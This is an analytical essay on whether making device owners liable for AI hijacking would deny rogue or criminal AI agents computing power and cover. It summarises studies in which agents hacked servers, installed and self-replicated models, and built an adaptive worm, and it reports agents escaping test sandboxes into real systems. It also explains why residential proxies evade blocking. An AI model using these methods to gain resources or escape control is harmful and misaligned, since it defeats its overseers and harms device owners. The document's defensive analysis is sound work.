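# Hardening incentives as a way to deny rogue AI agents access to hijacked machines

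## The proposal and the chain of effects it depends on

A hardening incentive is a rule or a cost that gives people a reason to make their devices harder to break into. Fines, insurance premiums and the threat of a lawsuit can all work this way. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested that people should be liable if an advanced AI takes over their equipment in the course of causing a catastrophe. Those harmed could then sue the equipment's owners, which would give owners around the world a reason to secure their machines beforehand.

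AI systems run on computers, and they can already break into other people's. Better-secured machines would therefore seem to leave fewer resources for an AI that has escaped its operator's control or one that works for a criminal. Whether the reduction would be meaningful or only slight depends on how owners respond to the threat of a lawsuit, how useful a hijacked machine is to an AI, and what the AI can get by other means.

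### Buterin's proposal

Buterin made the suggestion in *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up to the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name is short for "defensive acceleration", though the "d" also stands for "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". The idea is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority.

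The criticism of the first essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that building defences would be a fine plan if we had half a century, but human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin therefore asked which regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short, and his first answer was liability.

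Buterin liked liability because it does not depend on a guess about how the technology will develop. His example of a rule that did depend on one was SB-1047, a California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 then reached the state of the art on a training budget of about $6 million. A liability rule applies to harm regardless of what the model cost to train. But Buterin conceded that liability leaves a large gap, because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster and lawsuits do not reach them.

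Buterin went through the usual candidates for who should pay, starting with users. Users decide what the AI does, so making them liable pushes people towards AI that stays under human direction, and it gives companies little excuse to surveil customers or lock them out. The standard objection is that a user may be poor or anonymous, with no way to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin thought people overstate this, since a developer's average customer is worth suing and would demand safe products. But he accepted that somebody with money needs a reason to take care, so he also considered deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it. Both are hard to hold to account for a model that anyone can download, but he thought this was manageable because he expected the most powerful models to stay closed.

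Buterin then devoted three sentences of the essay to a less familiar idea. Looking for other parties with the means to pay, he proposed to "put liability on owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over" (for example, by hacking) in the course of some "catastrophically harmful action". An owner whose hijacked machine merely sent spam would owe nothing under this rule. He argued that such liability would press everyone to do the hard work of securing the world's infrastructure, especially in computing and biology.

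Buterin left most of the legal design open. He did not say whether an owner who had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to pay, or how a court should divide the damage among ten thousand owners whose machines each played a small part. He was looking for defendants with money, yet "any equipment" includes a family's home router, and the family can no more pay for a catastrophe than the penniless AI user can. The rule would probably also give households and cloud companies different degrees of incentive to secure their machines.

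*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes the opposite approach, in which whoever deploys a model is liable for everything it does, as if the deployer had done it. The argument is that such rules work best when the one party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility, regardless of fault. For a chatbot run by a large company, this looks more direct than suing the owners of hacked machines. It helps much less when the deployer is a criminal nobody can identify, or when an AI has copied itself to a machine its developer doesn't know about. In those cases, the owner of the equipment may be the only party a court can still reach.

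Buterin's stated aim was secure infrastructure, and he did not argue that hardening would starve an AI of computing power. That kind of reasoning appears a few paragraphs later, in the stronger measure he would turn to if liability proved too weak: the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He argued that a cut of that size could easily decide whether humans win or lose a fast-moving fight against a runaway superintelligence. One way to do it would be to build industrial AI hardware that stops working unless international bodies sign off on it every week.

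Combining the two ideas leads to a new claim, that securing ordinary machines might also deprive a dangerous AI of computing power without a global off-switch. Buterin designed the pause to exempt consumer laptops, whereas liability would apply to any device an AI could take over. He called both measures stopgaps, arguing that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He also warned against imposing liability everywhere, since small innovators benefit from not having to fear lawsuits.

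### AI agents and the machines they use

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running the model to get output is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can do it without the company that made the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Buterin defends the laboratories that do so in his November 2026 essay *Contra Scott on SURA*. His position is consistent with the d/acc principle that safety should not depend on the right people holding the most powerful AI.

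A model becomes an AI agent when software around it lets it take many steps on computers by itself. It can run a command, read the result and choose the next command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues goals in this way with little or no human oversight.

Two kinds of agent matter for the proposal. A criminally directed agent does what its criminal operator wants. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools to help with cyber operations. A rogue agent acts outside the control of its developer and operator, pursuing ends that neither intended.

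"Rogue" is a contested word. In July 2026 news broke that an agent running on OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many headlines called the agent rogue. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagreed, telling Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent was doing its task by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gives a compatible account, in which models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

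Woodward's objection is a good one against the picture of a machine in revolt. But the definition above does not require a revolt, and an agent's motives make little difference to the people whose systems it enters. Getting into Hugging Face's systems was an end that nobody at OpenAI had intended, and the agent pursued it beyond their control, even if it did so to serve a test that OpenAI had set. Agents that misjudge where they are also fit the definition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

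Rogue and criminally directed agents differ in the resources available to them. A criminal can supply an agent with money, accounts and accomplices, while a rogue agent starts with whatever access its operator gave it and has to find the rest itself.

The machines an agent might take over vary widely. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as storing a company's files or delivering a website. A GPU server has graphics processors, which are chips that carry out many calculations at once. Capable AI models need these chips to run at a useful speed. A router connects a home or an office to the internet, and its processor has little more power than that job requires. A device is hijacked when someone controls it without its owner's permission. A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices under one controller.

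The "resources" an agent gains depend on the kind of machine it hijacks. A GPU server could run the agent's model. A router could relay the agent's traffic to hide its origin, but could not run the model. An ordinary office server might be useful mainly for the passwords stored on it. A total count of hijacked devices is therefore a poor measure of what an agent has gained or lost.

Hardening means making a device harder to hijack. This is often routine work, such as installing the maker's security fixes, changing a factory password, or disabling unused functions. An owner can also replace the device or isolate it so that strangers on the internet cannot reach it.

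### Five links

For equipment liability to leave AI agents with fewer resources, five things have to happen.

1. Liability moves owners to harden devices that they would otherwise have left alone.
2. Hardening lowers the number of devices that an attacker is able to hijack.
3. With fewer hijackable devices about, attackers end up with fewer hijacked ones.
4. Fewer hijacked devices mean fewer resources for AI agents.
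5. The agents cannot make up the loss elsewhere.

The second link concerns how much hardening shrinks the pool of vulnerable devices, and the third concerns how much a smaller pool reduces the number that attackers control. Suppose that ten million devices are vulnerable and attackers control a hundred thousand of them. Hardening half of the ten million leaves five million, fifty times as many as the attackers were using. If vulnerable devices take almost no effort to find, the attackers may keep their hundred thousand. They will lose some if they have to search hard for each one, or if the hardening happens to cover the devices they already hold.

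The fourth link depends on how much of agents' computing power the lost devices supplied. If agents draw only a small part of it from hijacked machines, even a complete clean-up removes only that part. The fifth link concerns substitution, which means switching to another source when one is lost. An agent that loses a hijacked server but rents an equally good one the same afternoon is delayed by only a few hours.

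Buterin's own aim depends only on the first two links. If liability gets a hospital to secure its network, the hospital is safer, whether or not any AI agent has less computing power as a result. The claim about resources depends on all five links, so it could be wrong even if his argument for secure infrastructure holds.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding the longer chain is. Let *a* be the share of hijackable devices that owners harden because of the liability, and *b* the share of those that attackers can then no longer hijack. Let *c* be the fraction of the percentage fall in hijackable devices that carries over to hijacked ones, *d* the share of agents' resources that comes from hijacked devices, and *e* the share of the loss that agents cannot replace. Then

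$$\text{share of resources lost} = a \times b \times c \times d \times e$$

Because the effects multiply, middling values at every link produce only a small loss. If all five numbers were one half, agents would lose about 3 percent of their resources. One weak link can reduce the loss just as much. With four numbers at 0.9 and the fifth at 0.05, the loss is again about 3 percent. These values are only illustrations, but the same multiplication applies to any others, so if any of the five is zero, the loss is zero.

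Because the links multiply together, raising one from 0.9 to 1 increases the final effect by a ninth, while raising one from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles it. A government that wanted to deny resources to AI agents would therefore do better to find and strengthen the weakest link than to perfect a strong one, and the weakest link may have nothing to do with liability.

The formula is too simple in two ways. It treats resources as one quantity, but a law might eliminate hijackable GPU servers and leave routers as vulnerable as before, so the calculation has to be done separately for at least computing power and cover. The formula also assumes that the harm to an AI agent is proportional to the share of resources it loses, which can greatly understate or overstate the effect. A modest loss could stop an agent altogether if its model is too large to run at a useful speed on the remaining machines, while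 an agent that needs only one good server could lose ninety-nine out of a hundred and continue as before.

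## Running AI models on hijacked machines

### What a model needs from a machine

Whether a hijacked machine can run a capable AI model depends mostly on its memory. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. For every token the machine has to read through the model's weights, and it can do that quickly only if they fit in fast memory close to the processor. Their size follows from a multiplication:

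$$\text{weights in gigabytes} \approx \text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers usually release a model with two bytes per parameter. Users often round the numbers to one byte or half a byte, which makes the model smaller and slightly less accurate. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore takes up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter, 27 GB at one byte and 13.5 GB at half a byte.

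The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, ran the same model on two kinds of GPU. A card with 96 GB of memory could handle about six requests at once, and a card with 80 GB only about three.

Typical memory sizes limit how large a model each kind of machine could hold. The last column assumes half a byte per parameter and leaves no room for the operating system or the text the model is processing, so the real limits are lower.

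| Machine | Typical memory | Largest model that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Home router | 0.25–1 GB | 0.5–2 billion parameters |
| TV box | 2–4 GB | 4–8 billion |
| Gaming PC (graphics card) | 8–32 GB | 16–64 billion |
| Office server without a GPU | 32–256 GB | 64–512 billion, but slowly |
| Server with one 80 GB GPU | 80 GB | 160 billion |

An office server has plenty of memory but reads from it slowly. A data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's A100 can read about 2,000 GB per second from its memory, while an ordinary server can read perhaps 150. If every token requires reading 54 GB of weights, the GPU can produce at most 37 tokens a second and the server about three. An agent that used 300 replies of 500 tokens each to deal with one target would need about an hour on the GPU and 14 hours on the server.

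Some newer models narrow this gap by using only part of their weights for each token. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so an office server could in principle run it at a tolerable speed. But the server would be slow to process the long command outputs that agents have to read, because this takes a great deal of calculation, so ordinary servers are still poor machines for running an agent's model.

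An agent could instead try to pool many weak devices, but replies would be slow. A model with 122 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need about 41 TV boxes with 1.5 GB to spare on each. Every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each step took a twentieth of a second, one token would take about two seconds and a 500-token reply about 17 minutes. The work would be interrupted if any box dropped off the network.

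The weights also have to reach the machine and fit on its disk. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B between servers. The model took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. Transferring that much takes 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common in data centres, but 13 hours from a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. An agent can avoid the slow upload by having the new machine download an open-weight model from a public site, and some of the agents did this without being prompted.

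### Agents that copied a model to another machine

Researchers first tested the necessary skills one at a time. *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has 20 families of tasks in which agents had to obtain a model's weights, acquire money or computing power, install themselves on new machines and keep their access. Its results are now out of date. In 15 of the 20 families, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could already navigate the websites of companies that rent out computers, but they failed identity checks and struggled to set up lasting installations. AISI did not test the whole process, so a model that passed every part might still have failed to put them together.

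In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an AI agent could hack into a machine and run a model on it. Air and colleagues gave an agent one environment on a GPU server and placed a web application with a single, easily exploited flaw in another. The agent had to break into the second environment and install a model there, along with the software that would let the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

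The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead because they had no access to their own weights, which their developers keep private.

| Model directing the agent | Model it installed | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
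| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% |

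These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those runs as failures would cut its rate to 15 percent. But refusals offer little protection when a criminal has the weights, because the criminal can train the model to stop refusing.

Several models found it easier to break into a machine than to get a working copy of the model running on it. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs but got a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working copy in 29. Most of the improvement came in copying and starting up the model, which is ordinary system administration. Future models will probably be better still at this, whatever owners do to secure their devices. The small Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single A100, also outperformed an older Qwen model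 with more than four times as many parameters.

Air and colleagues then set up four GPU servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on the first. The model broke into the second server and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and so on. The last copy was running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In a laboratory version of the chain, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 percent of attempts on the second target and 6 percent on the third.

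Whether copies would multiply or die out in the real world depends on how many suitable machines each one finds before somebody shuts it down. If a copy tries *n* machines and succeeds on each with probability *p*, it leaves *n × p* new copies on average, and the population grows only when *n × p* is above one. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 percent, each copy would have to find at least four machines. At Opus 4.6's rate of 81 percent, two would be enough. Hardening lowers *n*, and it also lowers *p* on machines the copies can still reach. As models improve, *p* rises, so owners have to leave fewer machines exposed to get the same protection.

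The laboratory rates for *p* are surely too high for ordinary targets. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and had planted the flaw themselves. The web applications also stored login details for the whole server, which real ones rarely do, and no firewall or intrusion detection protected them. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find a suitable machine for itself. They suspect that finding one would be the main obstacle, because few servers on the open internet have the right GPUs. But the results date from May 2026, and current models would presumably do better on the same targets.

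A rogue agent that runs on a private model faces two further difficulties that a criminal content with an open-weight model does not. First, it would have to steal its own weights to copy itself. An agent running on Claude that installs Qwen has set up a helper rather than copied itself. Second, it might need a much larger machine. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 500 GB even at half a byte per parameter, which would require at least seven 80 GB GPUs.

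### Weak devices that borrow a model

A device can be useful to an agent without holding a model. Guan and colleagues showed this in June 2026 with a worm, which is malware that copies itself between machines. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they relied on stopped them. This one used an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine it encountered.

The design has two tiers. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. When it takes over a weaker device, it installs only the agent software, which sends prompts to a GPU machine and carries out the instructions it gets back. If one GPU machine goes offline, the prompts go to another. A weaker device also gives the worm a new position on the network, from which it may be able to reach machines it could not reach before.

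Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and smart devices. On average it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Single attempts to take control succeeded only 44 percent of the time, but when one failed, other copies tried again. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of requests to the model.

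In the 15 main runs, the worm used the laboratory's GPUs, although the abstract describes it as powered by stolen computing power. The researchers did not have enough GPUs to put real ones in every test network, so all the runs shared a pool of 30. In a separate test, they gave the worm administrator access to a GPU machine, and it set up the model in 22 of 32 attempts. Nobody has yet shown the worm finding GPU machines, breaking into them and running its model on them in a single experiment, but the separate results make it plausible that it could.

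The worm needed little computing power. Each run could send the shared pool about ten requests at a time, which two to four GPUs can handle, and that was enough for the worm to spread across about twenty machines. Removing a handful of GPUs would have stopped it from reasoning, unless it could get answers from somewhere else. Cleaning up the weak devices would have limited where it could spread but left its computing power intact.

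The test network was easy to spread through because every machine had at least one flaw, none ran defensive software, and each could reach all the others. The worm also did nothing to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore considers the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed, and notes that patching and dividing up a network would still cut off the worm's routes.

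Guan and colleagues recommend much the same defences:

- Owners can use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and can test and install patches faster.
- They can split a network into sections and demand a fresh login for every request, so that one hijacked machine does not open the way to the rest.
- They can remove software they don't need.
- They can watch for the traces this worm left, although a real attacker would try to hide them.

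Speed matters because the model could use public warnings about flaws newer than its training data. On three machines with such flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Weak devices deserve more attention when they share a network with GPU servers. A printer adds little to an agent's computing power, but an agent could use it to get into a research group's GPU servers on the same network. Hardening that printer, or moving it to a separate section of the network, protects the machines an agent would want most.

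To show how common suitable hardware is, Guan and colleagues estimated that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. Nvidia does not publish the number, so they worked it out from reported prices and about $472 billion in revenue. The estimate is rough, because at $40,000 each, the top of their price range, that revenue would represent fewer than 12 million GPUs, and some of it came from other equipment. An agent can reach only a small part of the world's GPUs.

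### Model servers that anyone can use

Some machrines already have a model installed, so an agent would not have to install one. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. It does not require a password, and a common configuration mistake exposes it to the internet. Anyone who finds such a server can send it questions without breaking in, and the owner pays for the electricity.

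Estimates of the number of publicly accessible Ollama servers vary widely. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total, but only about 13,000 on an average day and 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 over 293 days, with a persistent core of about 23,000. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, found nearly 20,000 listed on the search engine Shodan. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the security company Cyera.

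The daily counts are the best guide to what an agent could use at a given moment. Totals over longer periods combine addresses that were never open at the same time, and half of the addresses in the year-long scan appeared on five days or fewer.

Many of the servers would be of little use to a rogue agent. The most common model in the scans by Xu and colleagues was smollm2:135m, which has 135 million parameters, takes up just 271 MB and can hardly direct an agent. But a server may be able to run larger models than the ones installed on it, since an owner may have tried out a tiny model on a powerful machine. SentinelLABS found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, and it identified about 5,000 hosts that were both capable and online most of the time.

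*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) also lists 6,077 exposed servers running vLLM and 4,234 running llama.cpp in April 2025. The vLLM servers are especially worrying because people mostly use vLLM on machines with powerful GPUs. vLLM is also the program that Palisade's agents installed.

Ray, a system for spreading AI work over many computers, may be a bigger problem. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they did their earlier research. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of the rest as vulnerable or already hijacked, so the total is a poor estimate of how many GPU clusters an agent could take.

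Elzer and colleagues ran honeypots to see who looks for open model servers. Between June and September 2026, four fake Ollama servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79 percent of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. Most of the prompts were trivial tests, such as sums, and a few visitors tried to install cryptocurrency mining software. The decoys had no real model, so anybody who wanted useful answers would soon have left. The study shows that strangers constantly search for these servers, but it can't be used to estimate how much computing they steal from real ones.

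### What mining malware has extracted

Cryptocurrency mining gives a better record of stolen computing. Miners earn coins by running large numbers of calculations on computers, and criminals have long used other people's machines for this. They favour Monero, which ordinary processors can mine. Mining pools publish payments, so researchers can estimate how much the criminals have earned.

Illicit cryptocurrency mining on hijacked machines has earned substantial sums. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana, 2019) analysed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and linked more than 4.4 percent of all Monero to illicit mining, with some campaigns earning millions of dollars. One botnet of more than half a million machines mined up to $3.6 million worth of Monero (CoinDesk, *Botnet Infects Half a Million Servers to Mine Thousands of Monero*, 2018), or about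 $7 per machine.

Small devices yield far less. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) describes malware for the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, that earned its operators $6,300 in three months of 2017. Together, the infected devices made 2,400 attempts a second at solving the mining puzzle, a rate that a handful of good graphics cards could have matched at the time.

Even these figures overstate what the machines would be worth to an AI agent. Mining splits into small, independent tasks, so the output of half a million weak machines adds up. But those machines could not together run one capable model at a useful speed, for the same reason that the 41 TV boxes would take 17 minutes to write a reply.

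The more relevant change is that miners now go after servers. Two mining botnets discovered in 2026 consisted of only a few thousand servers each. *Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files* describes one that spread through database software. The Hacker News' *PoeLLM Malware Infects 3,400+ Servers to Expand Crypto Mining Botnet* (2026) reports that the other targeted exposed AI systems and had taken over more than 3,400 servers by October.

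The Ray campaign is the clearest sign that criminals already control machines fit for capable models. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers singled out clusters with A100 GPUs, the kind that ran Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's experiment. One hijacked cluster had a terabyte of memory. The miners used about 60 percent of a machine's processors and hid their GPU use so that the owner would not notice. They shut down rival miners and blocked them from returning. An AI agent looking for a GPU server would have to compete with these gangs, which would already control some of the machines.

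### Which machines matter most

The most useful targets for running models are servers with at least one 80 GB GPU that an agent can reach from the internet or from a neighbouring device. They have enough memory and speed, they are usually switched on, and their fast connections let an agent copy a model in minutes. Such machines are rare among hijackable devices. Even on the generous assumption that each of the 5,000 capable and reliable Ollama hosts has one such GPU, they would hold about 0.03 percent of the GPUs in the estimate by Guan and colleagues. But an agent needs only one, so securing most of them would mainly limit how many copies could run at once.

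Cloud and hosting companies may be better targets for pressure than the owners of exposed servers. Xu and colleagues followed Ollama servers with known flaws and saw at most 2.9 percent of the addresses upgrade to a safe version. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for about 47 percent of the exposure they recorded. Those companies could warn their customers and change the default settings, which might achieve more than threatening to sue thousands of customers who do not know that their server is open.

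Gaming PCs come next, and they are becoming more important. A good graphics card can hold Qwen3.6-27B at half a byte per parameter, although Palisade did not test the model in that form. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that benchmark scores can overstate what small models can do, but Qwen3.6-27B also beat its much larger predecessor, which supports the finding. If the trend continues, a hardening programme that covers only data centres will miss more of the useful machines every year.

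Office servers are useful to a rogue agent more for the GPU machines they may give access to than for their own computing power. Routers and TV boxes can't run any model worth stealing, so they are useful mainly for their home internet addresses.

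## Residential proxies built from hijacked routers and TV boxes

Every internet connection has an IP address, a number that tells other computers where to send their replies. Anyone can look up which company holds an address, so a website can usually tell a visitor on home broadband from a server in a data centre. It tends to trust the home visitor more. A residential proxy is a home device that relays a stranger's traffic. Rijo explains in *Explaining residential proxy* (2026) that the stranger's requests then arrive with an address issued by a consumer internet provider.

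Relaying traffic takes almost no computing power, so a router does it as well as a gaming PC. The router may be the better relay because people rarely switch it off.

### From the living room to the customer

Most commercial services use what engineers call a back-connect design, which Clark, Guan and Liao (2026) describe in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*. A request passes through it in four steps:

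1. The customer chooses a country or city and sends the request to a gateway, a server that belongs to the proxy company.
2. The company's control servers pick a home device in the right place.
3. The device passes the request to the website and sends the reply back the same way.
4. The website records the home's address as the visitor's.

The device opens the connection to the control servers and keeps it open. Home routers normally block connections started from outside the home but allow those started from inside, so the router's firewall does not block this one.

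The company that sells access often does not run the network. IPIDEA was one of the largest networks until Google acted against it in January 2026. Synthient's *IPIDEA ISP* lists at least eight brands through which it sold access. NetNut, owned by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies, let resellers offer its network under their own names. A customer may therefore not know whose devices carry the traffic, and a reseller may not know how those devices joined the network.

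Access to residential proxies is cheap. Oxylabs' *Buy Fast Residential Proxies* advertises prices from $4 per gigabyte. If a web page takes up 2.5 MB, a gigabyte covers 400 pages at one cent each.

Selling access to hijacked routers can be very profitable. AnyProxy and 5Socks had a little over 7,000 proxies and took in $46 million, according to GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks. That is about $6,600 for each place in the pool, compared with about $7 per machine for the mining botnet of half a million machines. The gap in yearly earnings is smaller, because the proxy business ran for much longer and replaced routers as it lost them. But it is still large enough to explain why a criminal would rather sell a weak device's address than its processing power.

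### Why the traffic is hard to block or trace

Blocking any address that sends abusive traffic, the simplest defence for a website, works poorly against residential proxies because their customers change addresses so often. In GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army*, 78 percent of residential addresses appeared in only one or two sessions and never came back. The attacker has already switched to another address by the time a block list includes one of these.

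Blocking an address also cuts off the innocent family whose device was hijacked, and often other people too, because some internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and Li (2026) found that over 40 percent of the traffic at a large content delivery network came from less than 2 percent of the active addresses. Blocking one of those addresses because of one hijacked TV box could shut out a whole neighbourhood.

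A website can instead limit how many requests it accepts from each address, but this is almost useless against a large pool of addresses. In May 2026 the security firm Qurium investigated bouts of data scraping, the automated copying of websites, that had disrupted organizations it hosts. *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the requests were spread evenly across more than 1.4 million addresses. If each address had sent one request a minute, slower than a person clicking through a site, together they would have sent about 23,000 requests a second.

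Timing gives websites a better clue. The website sets up the basic connection with the home device, which answers quickly, but it sets up the encryption with the customer's computer, which may be on another continent. Clark and colleagues note that the gap between the two response times is often large enough to reveal a proxy. This test can work even if the address has no bad record, but it should work less well when the customer is close to the home device.

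An investigator who traces the IP address finds a household. The hijacked box there exchanges data with the proxy operator's servers but never directly with the customer, so even a thorough examination of the box may not identify the customer. The investigator needs the operator's records, often from another country, and perhaps a reseller's as well. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, warns that the household may meanwhile get a visit from the FBI. Internet providers also struggle to detect the customer's traffic because it blends in with the household's.

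The control servers are the weak point because there are far fewer of them than devices. IPIDEA used about 7,400 to direct traffic for millions of homes. In May 2026, Dutch authorities seized 200 servers and took down a botnet of at least 17 million devices without any owner having to patch anything. *Botnet of 17 Million Devices Dismantled in the Netherlands* (Paganini, 2026) links the botnet to the proxy service Asocks.

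### Four ways a device joins a pool

Securing a device keeps it out of a proxy pool only if it would otherwise have been added through a security weakness. But many owners buy devices with the proxy software already on them, or install it themselves along with an app.

| How the device joins | Example | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker exploits a flaw or a weak password | Aisuru | Install updates, change the password or replace the device |
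| The manufacturer installs malware | XCPE | Unplug the device and buy another |
| An app contains hidden proxy code | IPIDEA, Popa | Remove the app, after working out which one it is |
| The owner agrees in return for payment | Bandwidth-sharing apps | Stop taking part |

**Flaws in the device.** Ordinary hardening helps most here, provided the maker still issues updates. Aisuru was a botnet known for flooding websites with traffic. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in October that its operators had changed their malware to make it easier to rent the hijacked devices to proxy services. An owner who had already fixed the flaw that let the malware in would have kept the device out of both the attacks and the proxy rentals.

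**Malware from the manufacturer.** In late October 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. In *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of the boxes, deliberately built in a backdoor, a hidden way to control a device. Videostrong sold access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and enrolled them in proxy networks. Google expected the takedown to also cut off at least 10 million other devices that those criminals had infected by other means.

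Even a careful buyer could easily have ended up with one of these boxes, because some models had Google's certification. The malicious code loaded only after the box had started for the first time, so Google's tests did not detect it. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026) reports that the backdoor could install up to three different proxy programs on one box, and that it reinstalled itself at the next restart if the user deleted it. Even a factory reset might not remove it. The box could appear to work normally, and by early November there was no known way for an ordinary user to check whether their home internet address was being rented out.

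Most of the usual hardening advice fails here. Updates from Videostrong would have come from the attacker. Putting the box on a separate home network protects the family's other devices, but the box still relays traffic through the same home IP address. Only unplugging it works reliably. A threat of liability might persuade people to unplug boxes they already suspect, or to avoid unknown brands, but it does not help them identify which boxes are infected.

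Buterin's proposal covers "operators" of equipment as well as owners, which could matter a lot here because a manufacturer that secretly keeps control of the boxes it sold looks much more like an operator than the family watching television does. If a court could reach the manufacturer, suing it would also put pressure on the one party that could have kept the malware out of all 1.3 million boxes.

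BadBox 2.0 was an earlier botnet of the same kind as XCPE. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes more than 10 million Android devices with preinstalled malware, none of them certified by Google. The malware also reached devices through a download when the device first started and through apps from unofficial stores (Claremont Graduate University, 2025).

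A proxy company can pay app developers to include its software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package of code, in their apps. The app works as advertised, for example by playing films, but also relays strangers' traffic in the background. IPIDEA grew largely in this way, and Google found more than 600 Android apps with code that connected to IPIDEA's control servers. According to The Hacker News, IPIDEA advertised more than 6.1 million IP addresses, updated daily. Reuters reported in *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) that Google announced on January 28, 2026, that it had taken legal action against the domains that controlled the devices and had added automatic protections for Android users.

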